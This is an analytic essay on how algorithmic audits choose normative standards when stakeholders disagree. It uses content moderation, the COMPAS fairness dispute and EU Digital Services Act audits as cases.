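# Normative Standards for Algorithmic Audits When Stakeholders Disagree

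## What an algorithmic audit is and what it measures against

An algorithmic audit compares what an automated system does with what it ought to do. Researchers and audit firms have audited search engines, advertising systems, face recognition and software that ranks job applicants. The practice has two older models. One is the financial audit, in which an independent accountant checks a company's books and signs an opinion on them. The other is the field experiment on discrimination, in which social scientists send employers matched job applications under different names and count the replies.

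*Context and Symmetry in Auditing* (Harvey, Moss and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as comparing a system's actual outputs with its nominal outputs, the ones it should produce. An auditor therefore has to decide which inputs to test and what the right outputs for them would be. Sometimes the right output is obvious, as with payroll software, which should pay people what their contracts promise. It is much less obvious for a filter that deletes hateful posts, a hiring tool that should treat applicants fairly or a chatbot that should stay politically balanced. The stakeholders in such systems, who include people who never use them, often disagree about what the right output is.

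Even a physical measurement can lack an agreed right answer. Motion-capture software uses sensors on or around the body to infer where a person's bones are, and Harvey and colleagues audited whether it got the dimensions of body segments right. The true length of a forearm could be the length of either of its two bones, or the distance between two landmarks on the skin, a distance that may change with the position of the arm. They compared the software's measurements with those from a tape measure, provisionally treated each set as true, and asked what would follow. This is a good way to expose hidden assumptions, but it does not by itself produce a pass or a fail.

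### The parts of an audit

An algorithmic audit has five parts: a system, a normative standard, criteria, evidence and an opinion. The system belongs to an organisation that auditors call the auditee. The normative standard states how the system ought to behave. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) lists ethical principles, standards bodies, regulations and other social norms as sources of such expectations. The auditor derives checkable conditions, called criteria, from the standard and uses evidence to determine whether the system meets them. The opinion is the auditor's formal conclusion on each criterion.

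*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) defines a criterion audit as an independent external evaluation, based on criteria, of whether a system "meets the requirements set by a normative framework", such as a law. The criteria are observable or verifiable conditions, all of which the system must meet, and each must be specific enough for an auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion on it. The auditor must be trained and accredited, and the criteria and at least some of the results must be public. Unlike a risk assessment, which can end with an open-ended list of concerns, an audit must reach a definite outcome.

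In the version that Lam and colleagues prefer, the auditee, rather than the auditor, tests the system and hands over documents. The auditor then checks that the documents are true, for instance by watching staff repeat a calculation, and publishes a report. They argue that auditors who ran the tests themselves would lack the distance to judge them, but concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping.

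Several of these researchers work at BABL AI, an audit firm, and they were applying New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The only analysis the law explicitly requires is of disparate impact, based on impact ratios. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group, so a tool that selects 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men gives women a ratio of 0.75. The ratio can change depending on whether "selected" means invited to an interview or hired, so Lam and colleagues require the auditee to justify its choice of definition and the auditor to judge that justification.

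They also went beyond the text of the law. Eight of their fourteen main criteria concern the statistics, but three concern who in the company answers for bias and three concern its risk assessment, neither of which the law specifies. They argue that nobody can trust a calculation without knowing how carefully the organisation made it. That seems right, but a company that failed only those six criteria could fairly object that the law doesn't mention them. A narrow reading has drawbacks too. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the New York law appears to have had too narrow a scope to change employers' behaviour much.

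### From a duty to a pass mark

The same problem is more acute in content moderation. Suppose a platform has a duty to "remove hate speech" and an auditor has to say whether its automatic filter fulfils that duty.

The duty to remove hate speech is the normative standard, and it depends on a choice of definition. Hate speech may mean what a criminal code forbids or the wider range of posts that a platform's own rules forbid. The auditor also needs a checkable criterion, such as "the filter deletes posts that attack people for their ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation within 24 hours". Someone chose those three characteristics and left out others, such as disability and immigration status. Someone also has to decide whether a post that repeats a slur in order to condemn it counts as an attack.

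Next, the auditor needs a metric, the quantity to measure. It could be recall, the share of hateful posts that the filter deletes, or precision, the share of deleted posts that really were hateful. People who fear abuse will care most about recall, and people who fear censorship about precision. Either metric needs a threshold, the value at which the system passes. The words "remove hate speech" don't specify that value. Taken literally, they would require a recall of 100 percent, which the platform could reach by deleting everything.

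An audit also involves choosing how to label posts, because people have to label a sample before anyone can calculate recall or precision. Suppose the sample contains 10,000 posts, of which the filter deleted 240, and two panels label the whole sample under slightly different instructions.

| | Posts labelled hateful | Of these, deleted | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 200 | 150 | 75% | 62.5% |
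| Panel B | 300 | 170 | 57% | 71% |

With a threshold of 70 percent, the filter passes on recall and fails on precision if the auditor uses panel A. With panel B the results are reversed, although the filter's behaviour is the same. The numbers are made up, but Harvey and colleagues point out that real benchmarks for toxic language can give dramatically different results depending on who labelled the data and what guidelines they followed.

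An auditor can make all of these choices sensibly and explain each one, but cannot derive them from the duty. A reader who sees only "the platform passed" therefore doesn't learn much.

### Who does the auditing

Companies conduct some audits themselves. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes internal teams that check code, training data and model quality before release and assess compliance with outside regulation. These teams can catch faults before they affect anyone. Outsiders tend not to trust them, partly because companies organise internal audits differently and rarely share the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) considers an internal audit function, on its own, too dependent on the company to give credible assurance.

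A company can instead hire an auditor, as large platforms must under European Union law. Lam and colleagues consider an auditor independent if it has no contract with the company it audits, or if it is paid under strict safeguards against conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues want the auditor's pay never to depend on its findings, but they doubt that this is enough, because an auditor may still suspect that its findings will affect whether it is hired again.

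Auditors' closeness to the companies they audit is a concern, as is money. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators within AI companies, with access comparable to that of internal risk teams. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko put the idea to Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo objected that auditors who are given a desk and invited to Friday drinks become friends with the people they ought to criticise.

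Journalists, academics and campaigners also investigate systems without permission. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits of public-facing algorithms. Of these, 29 were mainly about distortion, such as search results that favour certain news outlets, and 21 were mainly about discrimination. Auditors without inside access can collect a system's outputs automatically, write programs that pose as users, or pay real users to try the system. Lam and colleagues would not call this auditing in the conventional sense, because the investigators lack proper access. That seems too strict for the present subject, since an outsider who compares a filter's deletions with a stated rule is still measuring behaviour against a standard, though with less evidence.

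The outsider has unusual freedom to pick the standard. Bandy defines an audit in terms of "problematic behavior", meaning behaviour that causes or could cause harm. Bandy's examples of harm, taken from a professional code of ethics, include "unjustified" injury and "unjustified" disclosure of information. The whole normative standard depends on the word "unjustified", and each investigator has to decide what it means. A hired auditor may have too little freedom, since even someone with no financial tie to a company can end up checking it against rules that the company wrote.

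### Five things stakeholders can disagree about

When an audit's result comes out, people may reject it for quite different reasons. It helps to separate five of them.

- The facts: a civil rights group believes that a filter deletes posts in a minority dialect more often than comparable posts in the standard language, and the company believes that it does not.
- How a rule applies to a case: two moderators accept the same ban on comparing ethnic groups to animals, but only one of them thinks that it covers a cartoon of a single minister as a rat.
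- The metric or threshold: a regulator wants to count the hateful posts that stay online, while the platform wants to count how often users saw them.
- The ranking of values: people whom threats have driven off a platform would give up some satire for a stricter filter, and the satirists would not.
- Who has authority to decide: a government wants parliament to define hate speech for the whole country, while the members of a self-run forum want to define it for themselves.

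More data can end the argument about the dialect, provided both sides agree on what makes two posts comparable. A clearer rule with worked examples might settle the dispute about the cartoon, but no amount of data can show that the satirists should want a stricter filter.

Disputes about metrics are harder to classify. Some are technical, while others appear technical but are about values, as with recall and precision above. Lam and colleagues mention the long argument among experts over mathematical definitions of fairness, and note that whoever designs audit criteria has to deal with this disagreement while keeping the criteria workable.

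Whether a rule is right and who has the authority to make it are also separate questions. Someone can think a rule is mistaken and still accept that parliament had the right to make it, or agree with all of a company's policy and deny that a company should be writing it. The question of authority applies to audit criteria too, and Lam and colleagues think there is good reason to fear that companies will shape auditing standards in their own interest.

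Real complaints mix these together. "The filter is biased" could express any of the five, and an auditor who responds by collecting a bigger sample is assuming the dispute is about facts.

### The missing criteria for the most advanced systems

Auditors of hiring tools in New York have a statute to start from, but Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that there was "no universally accepted or sufficiently granular set of auditing criteria" for frontier AI. They define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. They suggest assembling criteria from regulation, international standards, industry practice and companies' own commitments, with experts filling the gaps.

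They also want criteria to be comparable across audits and auditors to be free to define their own metrics and conditions for success instead of checking the ones a company has picked. These aims are in tension. One of their remedies is for auditors to register metrics and success conditions before seeing any results. This stops an auditor from changing the standard to suit the outcome, but it does not settle what the standard should be.

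Their four "AI Assurance Levels" express how confident an auditor is in a conclusion, not how strict the criteria are, so they do not fill the gap either. The lowest level is an audit of a few weeks or months with limited access, and the highest is continuous verification that could detect deliberate deception. An audit at the highest level could therefore establish, almost beyond doubt, that a company meets a criterion that is itself weak.

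Later work in 2026 has mostly dealt with the conditions auditors work under. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets baseline requirements for evaluators' independence, access and transparency. The standard helps readers decide whether to trust an evaluator, but gives little guidance on what the evaluated system should do.

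Audit criteria still vary widely. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing integrated AI systems, counted more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 different qualities, and over 66 percent of the audits it covered were concepts or proposals. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that much safety research assumes "we know unsafe behavior when we see it". That assumption doesn't work as a criterion, because two auditors may judge the same behavior differently. In September, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) found little agreement even on which risks matter most.

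SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the US government to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The companies' own minimum standards for their technical safety controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline.

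## Why measurements alone cannot produce a verdict

Since people argue so much about standards, an auditor might hope to do without them and simply measure more. If the auditor counts every post that a filter removes and every post that it leaves up, the numbers may seem to show whether the filter is working properly. They can't do that on their own, however good they are. The argument for this is short:

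1. A verdict is evaluative. "The filter passed" means that the filter behaves as it ought to, at least in the respect under test.
2. Measurements of behaviour do not entail an evaluation.
3. Any system automatically passes a standard read off its own behaviour.

An auditor therefore needs a standard from outside the system's behaviour to reach a verdict that could have gone the other way.

Even the most factual opinion depends on a standard, so Premise 1 is not too strong. The statement "the filter removed 80 percent of the posts that fit this definition" is a plain fact, but somebody had to pick the definition and the 80 percent threshold, and a reader who takes a pass as good news assumes that they picked well.

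Premise 2 is a case of Hume's law. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality moved from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. An auditor who finds that a filter removes 20 percent of posts cannot conclude from that alone whether it should have removed 10 percent or 30. Even after measuring who wrote the posts, how many people read them and how many complained, the auditor still needs a premise such as "a filter should not remove lawful posts". Words like "abusive" make this gap easy to overlook, because an auditor who counts abusive posts has already evaluated them.

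Some philosophers think Hume's law has exceptions. In 1964 John Searle tried to derive "Jones ought to pay Smith five dollars" from the fact that Jones had promised to. Critics replied that the derivation relies on a rule that people ought to keep their promises. Searle's example depends on a promise, and a log of removed posts doesn't contain any, so auditors can leave that debate open for now.

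An extreme case illustrates Premise 3. Suppose an auditor has no definition of hate speech and uses the filter's own removals as the list of hateful posts. The filter then has perfect recall and precision, but so would a filter that removed every tenth post at random, if it were judged the same way. Training a second model on the filter's decisions and using it as the judge is only a little better, because the second model will learn the filter's mistakes too. Comparing this month's removals with last month's shows whether the filter has changed, but the filter may have been wrong in both months.

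When researchers have no agreed right answer, they sometimes test whether a system's outputs are repeatable, or similar across groups. A filter that removes everything would do well on both tests, and Harvey and colleagues point out that neither fully establishes whether a system measures what it is meant to measure.

An auditor can still learn from what a system does. They might notice that a filter always leaves up posts that quote a slur to condemn it, and decide that this is a good rule. The rule then belongs in the standard because it is good, and it would belong there even if the filter broke it.

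### Independent of what?

People who call for independent standards may mean independent of the system, the auditee or the auditor. The argument above shows only that a standard must be independent of the system, meaning that its content must not depend on what the system does. A platform can write such a standard itself. For example, if its rules ban incitement, a filter that leaves incitement up fails the platform's own standard.

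The case for a standard independent of the auditee rests on incentives. A company that picks its own standard has a reason to pick one it already meets. If it can also rewrite its rules after seeing the results, the rules may end up only describing what the filter does, and then premise 3 applies after all. This worry is serious, but it is a claim about how companies behave and needs its own evidence.

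There are separate reasons to want a standard that the auditor did not invent, even if the auditor's own standard isn't wrong. Two auditors with their own standards could give the same filter opposite verdicts, and either could choose a standard after looking at the data to get the result they wanted.

An independent auditor does not guarantee an independent standard either. *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) describes how HireVue, a company that screens job candidates, hired an outside firm to audit it. The firm found no bias, but HireVue had kept its most controversial features out of the audit, such as facial analysis and predictions of job performance.

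### One filter under two standards

Suppose a filter removes 200 of 1,000 posts. Standard A forbids only incitement to violence, while Standard B also forbids dehumanising speech, such as calling an ethnic group vermin. Everyone agrees on which posts incite and which dehumanise, so they dispute neither the facts nor how to read the rules.

| | Posts that should go | Of these, removed | Misses | Wrongful removals | Total errors |
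|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard A | 120 | 110 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Standard B | 260 | 180 | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The filter makes 100 errors under either standard, so an auditor could report 90 percent accuracy without saying which standard the figure came from. The total is the same because standard B forbids 140 more posts, and the filter happened to remove exactly half of them.

Under standard A, the filter mostly errs by removing posts that should have stayed, while under standard B it mostly errs by leaving up posts that should have been removed. The obvious remedy is to loosen the filter under A and tighten it under B. An engineer who acted on one audit would probably make the filter worse by the standard used in the other.

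A sample of 100,000 posts would make both rows of the table more precise, but it would not determine which row the auditor should use. The auditor can publish both rows and identify the decisions that are errors under both standards, but cannot give a single verdict on the filter without choosing between the standards.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known dispute in algorithmic auditing, over COMPAS, has the same structure. COMPAS is a tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. An interviewer asks the defendant up to 137 questions, and the software combines the answers with the defendant's criminal record to give a score from 1 to 10. Its developer was then called Northpointe.

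In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the analysis. The journalists obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and checked who was arrested for a new crime within two years. They counted any score above 4 as higher-risk, because Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 "low". This part of the analysis covered 7,214 defendants, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

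| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share arrested again | 51% | 39% |
| Of those not arrested again, share with a higher-risk score | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| Of those arrested again, share with a low score | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Of those with a higher-risk score, share arrested again | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the two middle rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have had a higher-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have had a low score.

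Northpointe replied that these error rates were the wrong thing to compare. In its view, a higher-risk score should be equally predictive whoever receives it, a condition that statisticians call predictive parity. The bottom row shows that COMPAS came close. (Whether 63 and 59 percent are close enough is another threshold that the data don't supply.)

Some critics also said that a cut-off of 7 would have been more suitable than ProPublica's 4. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that a significant gap in error rates remained at 7.

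### Why COMPAS could not meet both criteria

Chouldechova also showed that the gap was no accident. For any group and any tool that sorts people into high-risk and low-risk,

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

where:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk label who do reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but have a high-risk label.
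- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people who reoffend but have a low-risk label.

Counting people shows where the identity comes from. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 50 percent, 500 reoffend. A tool with an FNR of 0.3 flags 70 percent of them, or 350. If its PPV is 0.6, those 350 are 60 percent of everyone it flags, so it must also flag about 233 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, or 46.7 percent.

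In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 30 percent and the same PPV and FNR, the tool correctly flags 210 of the 300 reoffenders and wrongly flags 140 of the 700 non-reoffenders, an FPR of only 20 percent. When the PPV is fixed, wrong flags rise in proportion to correct ones. The group with the higher base rate therefore has more wrong flags and fewer non-reoffenders, which gives it a higher FPR.

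If two groups have different base rates and the tool has the same positive predictive value (PPV) for both, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups. The only useful exception is a tool that never flags anyone wrongly. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores on a scale. Unless prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, three conditions cannot all hold: a given score means the same risk in both groups, reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and non-reoffenders do too.

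A designer can equalise the error rates instead, but this makes other measures worse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with a simulated population of 20,000, split equally between a group with a base rate of 50 percent and a group with a base rate of 30 percent. With one cut-off for everyone, the false positive rates are 26.7 and 9.3 percent. A lower cut-off for the second group raises its false positive rate to 26.9 percent and makes the false negative rates nearly equal too. But among those labelled high-risk in the second group, the share who reoffend falls from 68.5 to 53.9 percent, and overall accuracy drops from 75.1 to 72.9 percent. Some people in the second group are also now labelled high-risk when people in the first group with the same level of risk are labelled low-risk.

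Earlier proofs dealt with particular combinations of criteria, while *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) considers every finite checklist of criteria and recovers the earlier results as the checklist grows. However, *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real-world datasets in which the trade-offs were often milder than the theorems suggest. An auditor who accepts roughly equal rates may therefore be able to satisfy both camps, but someone still has to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

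*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that a tool can exactly satisfy both criteria if people change their behaviour in response to it. Chouldechova's identity implies that an imperfect tool can do this only if those changes make the base rates equal. This could matter a great deal to a legislator designing a bail system, but it doesn't help an auditor who already has two years of arrest records with different base rates.

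### Why more data does not pick a criterion

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that ProPublica's dataset for two-year reoffending included too many reoffenders. Correcting this mistake lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent and changes the predictive values, but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. The correction made the measurements more accurate but gave no one a reason to prefer one criterion to the other.

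Data could end the dispute in one way. ProPublica and Northpointe both counted arrests, which depend on where the police look as well as on who commits crimes. If accurate records of offending showed equal base rates, one tool could in principle satisfy both criteria. Someone has to choose between the criteria only as long as the base rates differ. Equal base rates would therefore remove the conflict, but they would not show which side had been right about fairness.

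The usual principles do not settle the choice either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that "treat like cases alike" supports both sides. If people with the same score count as alike, the score should be equally predictive for all of them. If people who do not go on to reoffend count as alike, they should all have the same chance of avoiding a high-risk label.

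People who defend one criterion have to argue about what matters morally. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden holds that the only statistical criterion fairness requires is that a given score mean the same risk in every group, because otherwise the same score would be different evidence about different people. Deborah Hellman takes a middle position, arguing that a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives suggests unfairness but does not prove it, since the ratio also depends on the base rates. Lawyers also disagree. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes Megan Stevenson, who wrote in 2018 that most other researchers do not use false positive rates to measure racial bias.

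Chouldechova explains why the error rates might matter anyway. Suppose a court gives everyone labeled high-risk the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who never reoffend, the average penalties of two groups then differ by the gap between the maximum and the minimum, multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the maximum were twelve months and the minimum zero, the Broward County figures would mean that Black defendants who never reoffended received about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who never reoffended.

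The right criterion seems to depend on what the score is for. If the court used the same scores to decide who gets help with housing or addiction, a false positive would be a benefit, and the complaint would largely disappear. In pretrial detention, the false positive rate matters a great deal because each false positive may be a person jailed for no good reason. But an unequal rate is weak evidence that anyone built prejudice into the score, since unequal base rates are enough to produce it. These arguments support Chouldechova's description of fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

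### Audits that only describe

Auditors can publish their measurements without a verdict and let readers judge. This is a respectable way to work, and sometimes the best one, but it doesn't show that measurements alone can produce a verdict. It also gives up what most people want from an audit. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes an audit as an evaluation meant to hold people accountable.

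Describing how a system behaves seems to be enough when everyone already shares the standard for judging it. In 2018, Gender Shades, an audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial systems that classify faces as male or female. They misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women and 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. Microsoft and IBM accepted the results and promised to improve. Two years later, a follow-up found no significant differences by gender or skin colour in the systems from the first audit.

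Buolamwini and Gebru needed a standard as well as figures to reach a verdict. Their standard was that accuracy should be as equal and as close to 100 percent as possible, and according to Geiger and colleagues, none of the companies contested the findings. Some critics of police surveillance rejected the standard. They did not want the police to have more accurate face recognition, so they did not see the improvement as a success.

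### Holding companies to their promises

Another objection is that an auditor only needs to check whether a company does what it says it does. That way, the auditor doesn't have to take sides on hate speech or fairness, and the company can hardly complain about a standard it announced itself.

A promise is a standard from outside the system's behaviour, so this proposal is consistent with the argument and adds only a place to find the standard. It also depends on the premise that companies ought to keep their promises, which hardly anyone will dispute. But promises are often inconsistent or incomplete. ShotSpotter sells police departments a network of microphones that detects gunshots. Geiger and colleagues report that the company publicly claims 97 percent accuracy, while one of its city contracts guarantees only 80 percent. A detector that was right 90 percent of the time would meet the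 contract's guarantee but fall short of the public claim.

Neither figure covers the main complaint of ShotSpotter's opponents, which is that cities install the microphones mainly in poor and minority neighbourhoods and send more police there as a result. Checking whether a company kept its promises may not address such a complaint either, because the company may have promised nothing about it. A platform that promised only to "review reported posts" could keep its word and leave all of them up.

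Even a full set of promises might not be enough, because someone can meet the letter of a standard and still defeat its purpose. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), which examines audits of software that analyses DNA evidence, warns that a badly designed standard can lend credibility to audits that appear to comply with it but do not achieve what its creators wanted. Promises are a useful minimum, but judging whether they are good enough takes a standard that they do not contain.

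### The politics of scope

Geiger and colleagues argue, more radically, that the scope of an audit and its criteria for success are political from the start, so using an outside standard does not make the auditor neutral in the dispute. A statistician can show that a coin is fair by tossing it many times, but no number of tosses could show that it would be fair to settle a particular question by tossing a coin.

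An audit of Pymetrics shows how much an audit's result depends on its scope. Pymetrics screens job applicants with games that supposedly measure qualities such as generosity. A team led by the computer scientist Christo Wilson checked its source code and its compliance with the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb under which each group's pass rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's. The system passed. The team did not judge whether the games were a sensible way to choose employees, and it tested for bias by race and by sex but not by the two combined.

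A made-up example shows why that last omission matters. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and a tool selects 40 white men, 50 white women, 50 Black men and 30 Black women. It selects 45 percent of men and 40 percent of women, a ratio of 0.89. It also selects 45 percent of white applicants and 40 percent of Black applicants, so it meets the four-fifths rule for sex and race separately. But it selects Black women at 0.6 times the rate of white women or Black men.

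Wilson's team said that the relevant US regulators did not recognise combined categories. Geiger and colleagues reply that New York City, San Francisco and Canada, among others, prohibit discrimination on combined grounds. *Data Patching* (2026) argues more generally that a formal audit may miss disability, accuracy or applicants' experience, depending on its standard.

Geiger and colleagues conclude that auditors should stop trying to certify systems where there is no stable consensus and instead help the public investigate and argue about them. They call this a shift from "matters of fact" to "matters of concern", terms borrowed from the sociologist Bruno Latour. They are right that choosing a scope needs as much justification as choosing a threshold, and that a passing result can end a debate that should continue.

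But their criticism doesn't remove the need for standards. They judge the audits they discuss by whether each one built the public's capacity to hold institutions to account, which is itself a controversial standard. Someone also has to decide whether a court may keep using a risk score while the public argues. If nobody gives a verdict, the score stays in use, which suits one side.

Green (2021) likewise wants to widen the question, and argues that doing so offers an escape from the impossibility of fairness. Green would ask whether and how an algorithm can promote justice in practice, rather than compare error rates. That may well be the better question, since a county that stopped jailing people based on predictions would have much less reason to care which error rates were equal. But judging whether an algorithm promotes justice requires a conception of justice, and people disagree about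 that at least as much as they do about error rates.

### Moral realism and relativism

Using an outside standard does not require moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. Realists believe that there are moral facts, but they have no reason to expect a list of removed posts to include those facts.

The hardest case for this argument is the realist view that moral facts are a kind of natural fact. If, for instance, wrong acts simply are those that cause needless suffering, then measuring needless suffering would be measuring wrongness, and premise 2 would look doubtful. But the auditor would still have to know that this theory of wrongness is true, which the filter's behaviour cannot show, so the theory would be serving as the standard.

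Relativists, who think moral claims are true or false only relative to a culture or some other framework, can accept the argument too. They can say that a filter behaves badly by one country's standards and well by another's, but neither standard comes from the filter. Even someone who believed that right and wrong depend entirely on what the platform's owners approve of could find that the filter removes posts the owners wanted to keep. Someone who thinks all moral claims are false can still say that the filter fails standard B without recommending standard B.

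Realists and relativists interpret disagreements over standards differently. A realist will usually say that ProPublica and Northpointe cannot both have been right about what fairness requires in the same bail decision, so at least one was mistaken. A relativist can say that each was right by its own standard. A realist auditor has to give reasons for thinking a standard correct, while a relativist auditor has to say whose standard it is and why the people subject to the verdict should accept it.

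## Criteria written by the audited company

Even when stakeholders disagree about a standard, someone has to choose one. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on how online services handle illegal content and other risks, requires audits of large online platforms, and the platforms have mostly chosen the standards themselves. The published audit reports show what standards companies write and what auditors do with them, so they provide some evidence on whether a standard should be independent of the company being audited.

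### How the audit works

The Act places its strictest duties on "very large" platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each of them to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to assess whether it has met its duties. Some duties are easy to check, such as publishing reports on content moderation. Others are very broad. Article 34 requires platforms to assess "systemic risks" from their services, including risks to fundamental rights, civic discourse and public health. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks with "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures.

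The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023) sets out most of the procedure:

1. The platform picks an auditor, checks that it is competent and independent, and signs a contract with it. The audit report must include the contract.
2. Before the auditor starts work, the platform hands over a description of its internal controls, its past and present measurements, and its benchmarks (Article 5(1)(a)). A benchmark is the platform's own working definition of what a duty requires, such as the number of hours that counts as "promptly".
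3. The auditor defines the audit criteria "on the basis of" this information (Article 10(2)(a)) and decides how large a failing has to be to matter.
4. The auditor tests the internal controls and analyses whether the platform complied, with further tests wherever it has reasonable doubts.
5. The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty, which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion with high confidence must explain why.
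6. If the report is not fully positive, the platform has a month to say how it will follow the recommendations, or to justify not following them. It must publish the audit within three months of receiving it.

A single negative conclusion makes the auditor's overall opinion on the platform's legal duties negative. CCIA Europe, a trade association for computer, communications and internet companies, called this rule disproportionate in its *Feedback on the Digital Services Act's Draft Delegated Regulation* (2023). The rule also gives platforms a strong reason to choose benchmarks they can easily meet.

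### How the final text differed from the draft

The Commission published a draft of these rules in May 2023 and changed an important clause before adopting them in October. Holistic AI's *Digital Services Act* compares the two versions. In the draft, one ground for a conclusion of "positive with comments" was that the auditor had applied criteria different from the platform's benchmarks. In the final text, that ground became that the auditor "includes remarks on the benchmarks".

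In *Rules for external audit under the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)*, the accounting firm Deloitte, which audits platforms under the Act, listed the use of different criteria among the draft's grounds for comments. After the final text came out, Deloitte wrote that the Commission had removed any suggestion that auditors could substitute their own criteria for management's. It said numerous auditors and platforms had recommended the change.

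Suppose a platform has to handle complaints in a "timely" manner. It sets its own benchmark at 72 hours and takes 60, but the auditor thinks anything over 48 is too slow. Under the draft, the auditor could have applied the 48-hour limit and reached a negative conclusion. On Deloitte's reading of the final text, the platform passes, and the auditor may remark that 72 hours seems long.

Auditors asked for less power over the criteria. According to the European Commission's explanatory memorandum (2023), which summarises the consultation, audit firms said they would struggle to set criteria independently if neither the platforms nor anyone else supplied benchmarks. They feared that results would not be comparable and that writing the criteria might compromise their independence. Some respondents suggested that third parties could write the criteria instead, possibly through a standards body.

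Anna Morandini, in the DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits*, reads the final text of the regulation as leaving auditors to define the criteria, rather than as settling the matter in the platforms' favour. She reports that large audit firms opposed giving auditors this role because they feared a race to the bottom.

Both sides can cite the regulation. One recital, a passage that explains the binding articles, says that auditors should draw up their methods "without influence from the audited provider", but also that they should base the criteria on the provider's benchmarks. Another says that an auditor who finds a platform compliant "according to the benchmarks", but has remarks on them, should conclude "positive with comments". This fits Deloitte's reading. But a criterion can be based on a benchmark and still be stricter than it, and the second recital does not address cases where the auditor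 thinks the benchmark falls short of the law.

### The first reports

The first audits covered 19 services and came out in late 2024. Three of the "Big Four" accounting firms did 17 of them. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, among others, while KPMG audited TikTok and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. FTI Consulting audited X.

Daniel Holznagel read most of the reports and expected to find auditors explaining what each duty required. His paper *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* describes how EY's criteria for Facebook mostly repeated the words of the Act. Where Facebook had a working definition, EY added it under the heading "Management's definition". For example, Article 20(4) requires platforms to handle users' complaints in a timely way, and Facebook defined "timely" and "without undue delay" as 72 hours.

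EY was fairly open about this approach. Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, "EY will not provide … opinions of legal interpretation". In its assurance report, EY makes Meta responsible for "making interpretations, defining ambiguous terms". Holznagel found no place in the Facebook audit where EY interpreted the Act in substance or explained why one of Meta's definitions was inadequate.

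Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer a way of recommending posts that does not rely on profiling the user. Campaign groups complained that this option was "non-sticky" on Facebook and Instagram, meaning that the user's choice did not last. EY did not mention this as a problem. Holznagel attributes the omission to a missing criterion, because EY had never worked out that Article 38 might require an effective choice. Facebook would pass a criterion that only required the option to exist, but would probably fail one that required the user's choice to last.

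The auditors were most cautious about systemic risk. When EY audited YouTube's risk assessment, it inspected the scores and thresholds YouTube had used, but its report does not make clear whether EY questioned them. EY also stated that it gave no assurance about how YouTube's algorithms were designed, run or monitored. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports. This is a large gap in an audit of a service that uses algorithms to choose most of what its users see.

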